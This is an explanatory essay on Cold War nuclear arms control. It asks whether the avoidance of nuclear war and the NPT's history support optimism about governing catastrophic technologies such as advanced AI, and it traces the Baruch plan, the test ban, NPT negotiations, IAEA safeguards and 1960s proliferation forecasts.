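# The Cold War, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the control of catastrophic technologies: does history support optimism?

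## What is the case for hope from the Cold War?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and their allies, that began soon after the Second World War and ended when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. For much of that time each side could have destroyed the other's cities with nuclear weapons in under an hour, but neither did. Historians and strategists still disagree about why, and the answer matters for other technologies too. Nuclear weapons were the first clear case of a catastrophic technology, meaning one whose use, misuse or failure could kill a large share of humanity or permanently damage civilisation. If people managed nuclear weapons deliberately and fairly well, that looks like evidence that they could manage the next catastrophic technology.

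*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, is one of the clearest statements of the hopeful view. Kissinger had helped run American foreign policy under President Richard Nixon, and Allison is a Harvard scholar of international security. They rank the avoidance of nuclear war and the slow spread of the bomb among America's most significant achievements, and they think the lessons of those decades are the best guidance available to leaders facing advanced AI.

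### From Hiroshima to the end of the Soviet Union

American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. According to the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft (2025), the Hiroshima bomb killed about 66,000 people immediately and some 100,000 more by the end of the year, and the Nagasaki bomb killed more than 80,000; other estimates are lower. The United States was now the only nuclear power, and its government considered giving up that position. In 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would hold all atomic weapons and no state could build its own. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it.

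American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb around mid-1953 and thought 1950 was the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, only months after that forecast circulated, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy. Both countries then developed hydrogen bombs, which fuse light atoms and can release as much energy as millions of tons of TNT, compared with thousands for the first bombs. The United States tested its first such device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union had a comparable weapon by 1955.

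Most of the famous crises happened in these first two decades. Stalin blockaded the western half of Berlin in 1948. American troops fought Chinese troops in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and in 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a Berlin street. The worst crisis came in October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Within two weeks, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them.

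In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1968 they opened for signature the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most of the world's states have since promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The 1970s brought détente, a relaxation of tension, and with it a 1972 treaty that limited missile defences and agreements in 1972 and 1979 that limited the growth in missile launchers. But Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of 1979, the United States rearmed, and by 1983 the American and Soviet governments were about as suspicious of each other as they had been at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

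Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985. Two years later he and President Ronald Reagan signed a treaty to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. The communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 cut both countries' long-range forces, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

### The record in four figures

In the interview that Mecklin (2025) published as *Harvard’s Graham Allison on the second Trump administration*, Allison sums up the record as "80, 80, and 9": eighty years without a war between great powers, eighty without the use of nuclear weapons in war, and nine states that have them. The size of the arsenals adds a fourth figure to this record.

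- Uses of nuclear weapons in war since August 1945: none. The historian Francis Gavin points out that this held through a great many crises and even through wars that involved nuclear-armed states (Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is generally sceptical of nuclear alarm). Allison is less relaxed about it. He told Mecklin that Vladimir Putin seriously considered a nuclear strike on Ukraine in the autumn of 2022.
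- States with nuclear weapons: nine. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, the last of which does not admit to having them. Kennedy had warned in March 1963 of 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Panellists at a Harvard event in 2026 called the low number one of the "quiet successes" of the past sixty years, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026), which also reported a Harvard task force's finding that the arrangements behind it have begun to break down.
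- Warheads: roughly 70,300 at the peak in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of about 83 per cent. Both estimates come from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that they keep up to date.
- Wars fought directly between the superpowers: none. According to RealClearWorld's *The End of the Longest Peace?* (2025), no stretch without a war between great powers has lasted as long since the Roman Empire.

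Most of the fall in warheads came after the Cold War. Robichaud notes that the two superpowers still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when it ended, and Kristensen and colleagues place most of the reduction by far in the 1990s. The total also includes retired warheads that await dismantlement. Armed forces could use about 9,745 warheads, and Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that this number grew by roughly 130 in a year.

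The United States and the Soviet Union never fought an open war, though Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea. Kissinger and Allison make the broader claim that there have been 78 years of peace among the nuclear powers. That is too generous, because India and Pakistan have fought since both acquired the bomb, most recently in May 2025, when Indian forces struck Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI judges probably had nuclear roles.

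### The hopeful argument, premise by premise

None of the four figures contains an explanation. The hopeful argument supplies one, and then a forecast:

1. The danger was real. A nuclear war between the superpowers could have happened and would have been a catastrophe.
2. People saw the danger, including the people in charge.
3. They built restraints against it.
4. The restraints worked. Without them the record would have been worse.
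5. People can do the same again with other catastrophic technologies.

If all five hold, the record since 1945 raises the probability that people will manage later dangerous technologies. "Optimism" here means that claim about probability, and a person can reject it and still find the story encouraging.

For the first premise, Kissinger and Allison cite an American intelligence estimate from the time of the Cuban crisis that Soviet retaliation might have killed 62 million Americans, about a third of the population, even after a successful first strike by Kennedy. Hardly anyone disputes that a war would have been that bad. There is more disagreement about how likely war was, and for how long. Gavin thinks that, arguably, no real threat of thermonuclear war has arisen since the Cuban crisis.

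There is early evidence that people saw the danger. In July 1948 President Harry Truman told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that the atomic bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that the country had to treat it differently from rifles and cannons. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* includes the exchange, along with the writer Fred Kaplan's reminder that generals and civilian strategists spent much of the next seventy years trying to make it a military weapon. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other leading intellectuals issued a public warning in 1955. Reagan said in 1984 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and he and Gorbachev put the sentence into a joint statement at Geneva the next year. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin repeated it at Shenzhen in November 2026, as Ozimek (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration,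 pledge nuclear risk talks*. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The argument needs a third premise because people can see a danger without acting on it.

The restraints were of several kinds, and the oddest was deterrence: preventing an attack by threatening a response that would cost the attacker more than it could gain. As Kissinger and Allison explain it, deterrence takes both the means to retaliate and a believable will to do so. The means have to survive the enemy's first blow, so each superpower spread its weapons over submarines, bombers and land-based missiles; an enemy who found a way to destroy one of these would still face the other two. Once both sides had such forces, neither could attack without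 bringing about its own destruction. Strategists called this condition mutual assured destruction. The United States also stretched the threat to cover its allies, and promised to defend them partly so that they would not want bombs of their own. That was a restraint on proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. (Robichaud calls this "horizontal" spread, as against the "vertical" growth of arsenals that already exist.)

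Other restraints were technical or diplomatic. Engineers fitted weapons with electronic locks that only the right code would open. Diplomats negotiated the test ban, the NPT and the limits on missiles and missile defences. The arms agreements needed verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others were complying. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, each side relied largely on "national technical means", its own satellites and sensors, and so had less need of inspectors on the other's soil. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) credits this with building a foundation of trust. Missiles and submarines were also large enough to count in photographs, which made verification easier. The superpowers had also agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, a good example of what Kissinger and Allison call "islands of shared interests".

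The fourth premise, that the restraints worked, is harder to test than the others because it is counterfactual. Archives can show what leaders feared and what they signed, but nobody can rerun the Cold War without the treaties to see what would have happened. Supporters are often confident anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits arms-control treaties with allowing the United States and Russia to make their enormous cuts. Allison, talking to Mecklin, compared the whole postwar order to a dam that holds back events which would otherwise have come naturally. Had the Cuban crisis ended in a third world war, he said, the survivors would probably have shrugged that this is what happens every generation or two. His baseline is how often great powers fought in the past, and how large the achievement looks depends on how far one trusts that baseline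 for states with nuclear weapons.

Kissinger and Allison are more careful about the last premise than their reputation as optimists might suggest. "History is not a cookbook", they write, and they give several reasons why AI differs from the bomb. Proposals to pause AI, abolish it or hand it to a global authority remind them of nuclear-era plans that failed because leading states would have had to subordinate their sovereignty. They would instead carry over narrower measures, starting with early private talks between the leaders of the two strongest powers, the United States and China, and in time adding an international agency. They concede in their closing paragraph that "it is difficult to be optimistic", but say that the long peace should inspire people to try. They offer hope as a motive for acting, and a reader could accept nearly all of the essay and still not believe that the record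 makes success with AI more likely.

### Rival readings of the same record

The simplest alternative explanation is that the superpowers survived by luck, because a number of dangerous moments happened to end well. Someone who believes this can accept the first three premises of the hopeful argument but disputes the fourth, since luck, rather than the restraints, would explain their survival. The evidence is mostly near misses, incidents that could have led to nuclear use if one or a few events had gone differently. ControlAI lists the Cuban missile crisis, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow, and a Norwegian research rocket that Russian leaders briefly mistook for an attack in 1995. Allison, who is on the hopeful side, also grants the point about close calls.

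Other sceptics credit power and deterrence, and say the treaties followed. They too reject the fourth premise, at least where "restraints" means agreements, because they think governments already feared retaliation or felt safe under a superpower's protection, and would have done what the treaties required anyway. They often cite Korea, where General Douglas MacArthur wanted to invade China and use nuclear weapons there. A history from the Hoover Institution attributes Truman's refusal to fear of a Soviet nuclear response and of a long war on the Chinese mainland. No arms-control treaty existed at the time. Another explanation is the balance between two dominant powers, a view that International Policy Digest attributes to Nixon among others. It also quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who wrote in 1986 that the Cold War had produced the century's longest period of stability among the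 great powers. As for the spread of the bomb, a commentary hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations describes non-proliferation as voluntary self-restriction by states that feel safe largely because American power polices the wider system.

Kissinger and Allison would not see all of this as an objection, because they count deterrence among the lessons. But they also write that the superpowers "discovered" the stability of mutual destruction, and discovering something is not quite the same as building it. The difference also affects the fifth premise. If fear of retaliation was the main reason for the success, repeating that success would require a technology whose users face certain and ruinous retaliation, and a conference could not create that condition.

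The remaining view is that nuclear weapons were a special case, and that success in controlling them will not be repeated with other technologies. Its supporters can accept the first four premises and reject only the fifth. Robichaud notes that the 1940s also produced the first jet engines, microwave ovens, radars and electronic computers, and that virtually every invention of that era except the bomb has since spread around the world. He takes this as a hopeful sign that powerful technologies need not spread. But one could just as well conclude that the bomb was an exception because it needs rare materials and huge plants.

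These explanations could also each account for a different part of the record. American protection might explain the small number of nuclear states, luck might explain the absence of nuclear use, and the fall in warheads might be due mainly to the end of the rivalry. Anyone making the hopeful argument would then have to defend it separately for each of the four figures.

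## How did two rivals come to agree on the non-proliferation treaty?

The 1968 treaty was modest compared with the American government's 1946 proposal, which would have removed the dangerous parts of nuclear technology from national control. That plan failed within a year, for reasons that help explain the form of the later treaty.

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no adequate military defence against atomic weapons was possible and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. Two months later the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to control the technology. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, needed a proposal for his delegate to present. He formed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public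 power company, chaired the group. Three of the others were industrial executives, and the fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

### A plan to own the uranium

The obvious scheme was for states to promise not to build bombs and for inspectors to check on them. The consultants Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started with this idea but gave it up. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, they concluded unanimously that it offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare".

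The main trouble was that most of the steps towards building a power station were also steps towards building a bomb, so inspectors would constantly have to judge intentions. Inspection would also have to be extensive. A single gaseous diffusion plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, and inspectors would have to keep track of where a country's scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a dreary job, and pointed out that nobody could search intelligently for a factory whose operating principle they had never heard of. As long as countries ran rival programmes, each would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

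*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international body own the dangerous activities. Only uranium could sustain a chain reaction without help from another material, so whoever controlled uranium controlled the rest. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would also run the refineries and the reactors that could make bomb material, while countries would do the safer work under licence. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would not need to prove what it was for, because its existence would be the violation. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no state would start the next arms race far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

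The plan had weak points. It relied on "denaturing", mixing nuclear fuel with another isotope so that it would run a reactor but not explode, and other scientists soon objected that this would not work reliably. The consultants also left open what would happen to the existing bombs. Acheson's committee added that the United States would have to stop making bombs at "some stage", but not necessarily when the authority opened. The committee estimated that the early disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year effort by as much as a year. The consultants thought this acceptable because the American monopoly would end anyway.

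### What Baruch changed, and why Moscow refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan, but Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode written partly with AI in mind, describes how he rewrote it. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States had given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn what they wanted to know and then withdraw.

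Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to make a deal. Wallace and Acheson also thought the quarrel over the veto was meaningless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it whatever the Security Council's voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, so he could not easily back down.

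Bernard Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946 in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that opened with "a choice between the quick and the dead". Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, that each country punish violators under its own laws, and that the veto stay. The Americans wanted Soviet disclosure before they disarmed, while the Soviets wanted the Americans to disarm first.

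Neither government changed its position in the next six months, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history published by the Atomic Archive. Kihss (1946) reported for the New York Herald Tribune that the commission adopted the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

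A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin was fully committed to a bomb of his own from August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. His officials had reasons for suspicion beyond his temperament. Inspectors who mapped Soviet nuclear sites would also have mapped the targets for an American attack, which several American generals favoured. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely, though not necessarily because they thought an agreement was possible or desirable.

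The American army was shrinking quickly, and the bomb looked like the cheapest way to defend Europe. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to one with large concessions. By mid-1946 Truman had lost interest, and both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

Zaidi and Dafoe nonetheless find it remarkable that officials in the only country with the bomb seriously discussed giving it up. They credit the shock of the weapon and the feeling, just after a terrible war, that ordinary politics had failed. But support was thin. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been after atomic secrets, and enthusiasm dropped among politicians and the public. By 1947 Oppenheimer himself was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

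Secrecy also did damage by leaving American officials poorly informed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence came partly from a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. He would not discuss it, so few people could challenge his estimate. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Their estimate was much closer, but secrecy rules kept it from getting a proper hearing. Even the armed forces did not know how few bombs the country had. In January 1946 American planners drew up a target list that called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven by the end of that year.

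Domestic politics also got in the way. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives liked him, and soon regretted it. The atomic scientists, who were the strongest lobby for international control, spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme.

These are good reasons to think the Americans handled the matter badly, but Zaidi and Dafoe do not think better handling would have produced an agreement. They call the failure overdetermined. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a mortal threat to Moscow. They think only drastic changes might have led to an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union content to be the junior power. The evidence seems to support them, though it covers only one case and is mostly American. It also counts against the claim, sometimes made, that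 the world missed a brief chance in 1946 because of Bernard Baruch's vanity.

### From Atoms for Peace to the test ban

The next proposal was far more modest. In December 1953, with both superpowers building hydrogen bombs, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers contribute some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful use. He called this Atoms for Peace. The pool of fuel stayed small, but the agency became important. Governments agreed on its statute in 1956, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that it was not used for military purposes.

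This was the arrangement the consultants of 1946 had rejected, in which states ran their own nuclear programmes and outside inspectors checked them. Governments would accept it because no state had to give up a bomb or a uranium mine, and in the early years inspectors visited only the particular reactors or fuel stocks that a state had agreed to open, often because a supplier insisted. Meanwhile, Atoms for Peace spread reactors and scientific training around the world, which brought more countries closer to being able to build a weapon.

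The idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came from Ireland, a small neutral country. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised it at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in December 1961. The resolution called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire nuclear weapons. The first two articles of the NPT follow this outline closely. The resolution passed ten months before the Cuban missile crisis, so the idea did not come from fear after the crisis.

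Fear does explain the hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to send, translate and deliver. In June 1963 their governments agreed to link Washington and Moscow directly by teleprinter so that the leaders could reach each other quickly in another emergency. The agreement did not limit any weapons or concern any other country.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The treaty is often remembered as a response to the Cuban missile crisis and to years of growing public alarm about radioactive fallout. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg to argue that it was also about Germany.

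He argues that the Soviet government feared West Germany would get nuclear weapons and use them to challenge the division of Germany. Khrushchev's ultimatums over Berlin in 1958 and 1961 were an indirect way of expressing this fear. The Americans understood this, and Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, remarked that the Soviets might regard a West German bomb as a cause for war. By mid-1961 Kennedy was considering a trade in which the Soviets would respect Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would renounce the bomb, but he was not willing to force the trade on an ally whose security was at stake.

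The Cuban missile crisis convinced Khrushchev that confrontation could achieve no more, and the Soviet and American governments looked for a way to settle the German question without singling out West Germany. A test ban suited this purpose because any country that joined would be unable to test in the atmosphere and would find a bomb much harder to develop. In the talks around the test ban treaty, the two sides reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The United States also undertook to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently, and West Germany would risk losing that protection if it moved towards a bomb.

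Kennedy's government presented the treaty as compatible with continued nuclear competition. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told the Senate that it could increase American superiority because the United States was better at underground testing. He also told Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, that both countries should keep expanding their forces.

### China's bomb and the German question

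Neither France, which had tested a bomb in 1960, nor China signed the test ban. McNamara estimated that as many as eight more countries could acquire nuclear weapons in the near term: West Germany, China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. China tested a bomb on 16 October 1964. The CIA had described China as "near the margin of bare subsistence", so the test suggested that poverty would not stop others. Kennedy's officials had considered a preventive strike and rejected it.

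President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, what to do about the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Cameron, the committee feared that India and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) would follow China in acquiring them, that American influence in Asia and the Middle East would shrink, and that it would then be unrealistic to expect Germany not to seek its own. The Soviet government had begun to signal, publicly and privately, that it was worried too.

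The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a treaty while the United States planned to give its allies a larger part in nuclear defence. It had proposed a multilateral force, a fleet of missile-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The force was meant to make West Germany less interested in having its own bomb by giving it a share in nuclear operations, though the United States could veto any launch. The Soviet Union feared that the plan would bring West Germany too close to control of nuclear weapons. This disagreement was the main obstacle when each superpower offered its own draft treaty in 1965.

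The two governments settled the dispute in the second half of 1966, after more Chinese tests and new evidence that India was moving towards a weapon. The United States quietly dropped the fleet and gave Bonn a permanent seat on the Nuclear Planning Group, a NATO committee where allies would be consulted. The Soviet Union stopped demanding a public renunciation and stopped pressing for wording that would ban existing NATO "nuclear sharing", under which allied crews trained to deliver American bombs that stayed under American control in peacetime. The negotiators loosened the language of Articles I and II until both governments could accept it. Cameron borrows the phrase "strategic ambiguity" to describe this.

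Latin American governments had meanwhile produced a treaty without waiting for the superpowers. They had seen from the missiles in Cuba that their region could become a nuclear battlefield, and in April 1963 the presidents of five countries, including Mexico and Brazil, called for an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations, and states signed the treaty in February 1967 at Tlatelolco, in Mexico City. Members may not make or acquire nuclear weapons or let anyone else station them on their territory, and they accept IAEA inspections. In a separate protocol, the nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. The later NPT included no such promise and did not stop a superpower from basing its own weapons on an ally's soil.

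In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a global treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. They had left Article III, on inspections, blank. West Germany and its partners in Euratom, the European atomic energy community, already had a joint inspectorate and did not want IAEA inspectors to replace it. The final wording allowed states to make agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group.

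Non-nuclear governments won other changes. The August drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and Mexico was prominent among the governments that successfully pressed for an article on it. Italy objected to renouncing nuclear weapons permanently, and the superpowers replaced unlimited duration with a 25-year term, after which the parties would decide on the treaty's extension. The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

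### What the treaty requires

The NPT has eleven articles. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covered only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A country's obligations under the treaty depend on whether it meets this definition.

- Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states. They may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and they may not help a non-nuclear state to make or acquire them.
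- Article II is the counterpart. Non-nuclear states may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.
- Under Article III, non-nuclear states must conclude agreements with the IAEA and accept its safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check for diversion, on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Exporters may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to these states only if the material comes under safeguards. The nuclear-weapon states owe no inspections of their own programmes.
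- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as the state keeps to Articles I and II, and promises the fullest possible exchange of technology.
- Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It contains no timetable and no list of steps.
- Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its "supreme interests" at risk. It has to tell the other parties and the Security Council what those events are, but it does not need their permission. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and no other state has done so.

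Cameron thinks people often overstate how far the treaty was a bargain in which most states gave up the bomb in return for nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. He cites research by the political scientist Dane Swango, who found that membership and nuclear trade were only loosely connected. Members could keep working with countries outside the treaty, and the United States was reluctant to cut assistance to important holdouts such as Brazil.

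Cameron's account of disarmament follows Matthew Harries, a scholar of international security. Article VI required states to pursue disarmament measures but not to conclude them, and enough non-nuclear governments accepted this because they did not think disarmament was worth losing the treaty over. The article helped them show voters that they had not simply agreed to second-class status. It also gave them grounds to complain at a conference five years after the treaty took effect and at later ones.

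### How safeguards work

A non-nuclear member first declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. The government divides these facilities into areas and records what enters each area, what leaves and what should be there. It sends the figures to the IAEA in Vienna.

Inspectors then visit and compare the records with the material. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, take samples and measure radiation. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether someone has opened a container. Bulk material such as powder or liquid is harder to account for, because some always sticks in pipes and every measurement has an error. A discrepancy may therefore be due to theft or only to a poor instrument.

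The system is meant to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb. The IAEA defines this "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors are supposed to detect the loss of unused bomb-grade material within about a month and of low-enriched fuel within a year. They cannot physically prevent a diversion, but they raise the chance that it will be discovered. Other governments then have to decide what to do.

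Governments designed this inspection system in the early 1970s to check the nuclear material that states declared. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but its inspectors routinely visited only agreed points in known plants, so they had little chance of finding a secret one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member in good standing, had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The IAEA then drew up stronger rules, which states may choose to accept.

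Other gaps were just as deliberate. A country could take material out of safeguards for a submarine reactor, since the treaty forbids nuclear explosives rather than all military uses. It could design much of a bomb without handling any nuclear material. It could also build an enrichment plant openly, let inspectors in, stockpile fuel and then withdraw under Article X. The consultants of 1946 had wanted any national plant of this kind to be treated as a warning, but the NPT allows a state to own one.

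### Who stayed out

The treaty came into force in March 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. Many of the countries that had prompted it had not joined. India, which had worried the superpowers more than almost any other country, refused to sign. China and France already had the bomb and took more than twenty years to join.

| State | Became a party |
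|---|---|
| West Germany | 1975 |
| Japan | 1976 |
| Egypt | 1981 |
| Spain | 1987 |
| South Africa | 1991 |
| China | 1992 |
| France | 1992 |
| Argentina | 1995 |
| Brazil | 1998 |
| Cuba | 2002 |
| India, Israel, Pakistan | never |

West Germany, Japan and Egypt had signed the treaty by 1970 but delayed ratifying it. Membership alone does not show that the treaty changed what any of these countries did, since a government may join because it has already decided against the bomb.

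### Fear after Cuba, or a bargain between superpowers?

One account, more flattering to the superpowers, is that the Cuban crisis frightened them into cooperating and led to the agreements of the 1960s. The scholar Hedley Bull argued at the time, in words Cameron quotes, that the agreements served the two powers' shared interest in "the existing distribution of power". Cameron largely agrees, but he thinks the concern with war was sincere. He argues that American leaders wanted to prevent war by keeping a world with two dominant powers, and that they came to see that Moscow shared many of their anxieties.

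If fear after Cuba was the main cause, the agreements should have come soon after October 1962 and dealt with the weapons the superpowers had pointed at each other. The hotline fits this very well. The test ban fits it in part, since Khrushchev's change of course after Cuba made it possible. The NPT fits badly, because the decisive compromise came four years after the crisis, when the news was about China and India, and the treaty took no warheads away from either superpower, both of which kept building more.

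If the bargain reading is right, we would expect the rules to fall mainly on other countries, the two powers to settle the text between themselves, and their allies to resent it. Most of this happened. The inspections apply to states without the bomb, the superpowers wrote the main draft, and Cameron describes governments in both halves of Europe worrying about a joint superpower dictatorship over their affairs.

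The motives are hard to separate in what officials wrote, because the same people wanted to preserve American influence and protect American cities. John Foster, whom Cameron identifies as director of the American arms control agency, feared that staying out of a regional nuclear crisis could lead the United States to abandon its commitments all over the world. Intervening could start a war with the Soviet Union. Stopping the spread of the bomb reduced both risks.

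The cases where the two aims conflicted are more useful. A complete test ban would have slowed the arms race, but the superpowers kept underground testing. A strict rule against nuclear sharing would have kept allied crews away from the bomb, but the superpowers left the rule vague to protect the American position in NATO. Cutting off nuclear help to holdouts might have brought more of them into the treaty, but Washington did not want to lose them as partners. In each case, position or alliance politics took priority. This supports Bull and Cameron fairly strongly, although there is less evidence about Soviet motives than about American ones.

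The bargain reading explains the superpowers' behaviour better than that of other countries. It has no good explanation for why Ireland proposed the treaty, why Mexico organised one of its own, or why dozens of governments with no stake in superpower dominance agreed to be inspected. Harries offers a simpler explanation, which is that they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb. A country that could live without nuclear weapons if its rivals did the same had a reason to sign, whatever Washington and Moscow wanted.

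## Did the treaty slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Supporters of the NPT often measure its success by the gap between the 15 to 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and the nine that exist today. How much of that gap is due to the treaty depends on how good his forecast was and on what else kept countries from building the bomb.

### The forecasts of 1963

Kennedy took his figures from a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara gave him in February 1963. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) reproduces the memorandum's main table, which estimates how many years each of nineteen countries would need to reach a first test and how strongly each was motivated to try. McNamara thought his eight candidates might have the bomb by 1973, and that many more countries could follow soon after because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level.

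| Candidate | Motivation, as judged in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China | high | tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | moderate to high | secretly built a bomb in 1967 |
| India | low, but depends on China | exploded a device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998 |
| South Africa | not in the table | built six bombs, ended the programme in 1989 |
| West Germany | moderate | no bomb; joined the NPT in 1975 |
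| Sweden | unclear | dropped its programme in the 1960s; joined in 1970 |
| Japan | very low, but depends on China | no bomb; joined in 1976 |
| Australia | low | no bomb; joined in 1973 |

Two of the eight countries had a bomb by McNamara's date, and four in total eventually built one. Pakistan and North Korea also built bombs but are not in his table.

McNamara's list also rated each country's motivation to build a bomb. Canada was supposedly one or two years from a test, nearer than any other country without the bomb except China, but McNamara rated its motivation "very low". He rated most of the other rich countries on the list "low" or "unclear". He was mainly counting the countries that could build a bomb. That June, American intelligence agencies distinguished more openly between countries that could build nuclear weapons and countries that were trying to, in an estimate called *Likelihood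 and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*. According to Lavoy, they judged that eight countries besides France had the money and industry for a nuclear force within a decade, but that probably only China had started on one.

Kennedy's warning was conditional. Asked whether he still had any hope for the stalled test-ban talks, Kennedy (1963) answered in *The President's News Conference* that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then gave 25 as the top of a range that he called a possibility. He was defending an unpopular negotiation and had good reason to use the high numbers. The negotiation succeeded five months later, so the low number of nuclear states does not strictly prove him wrong.

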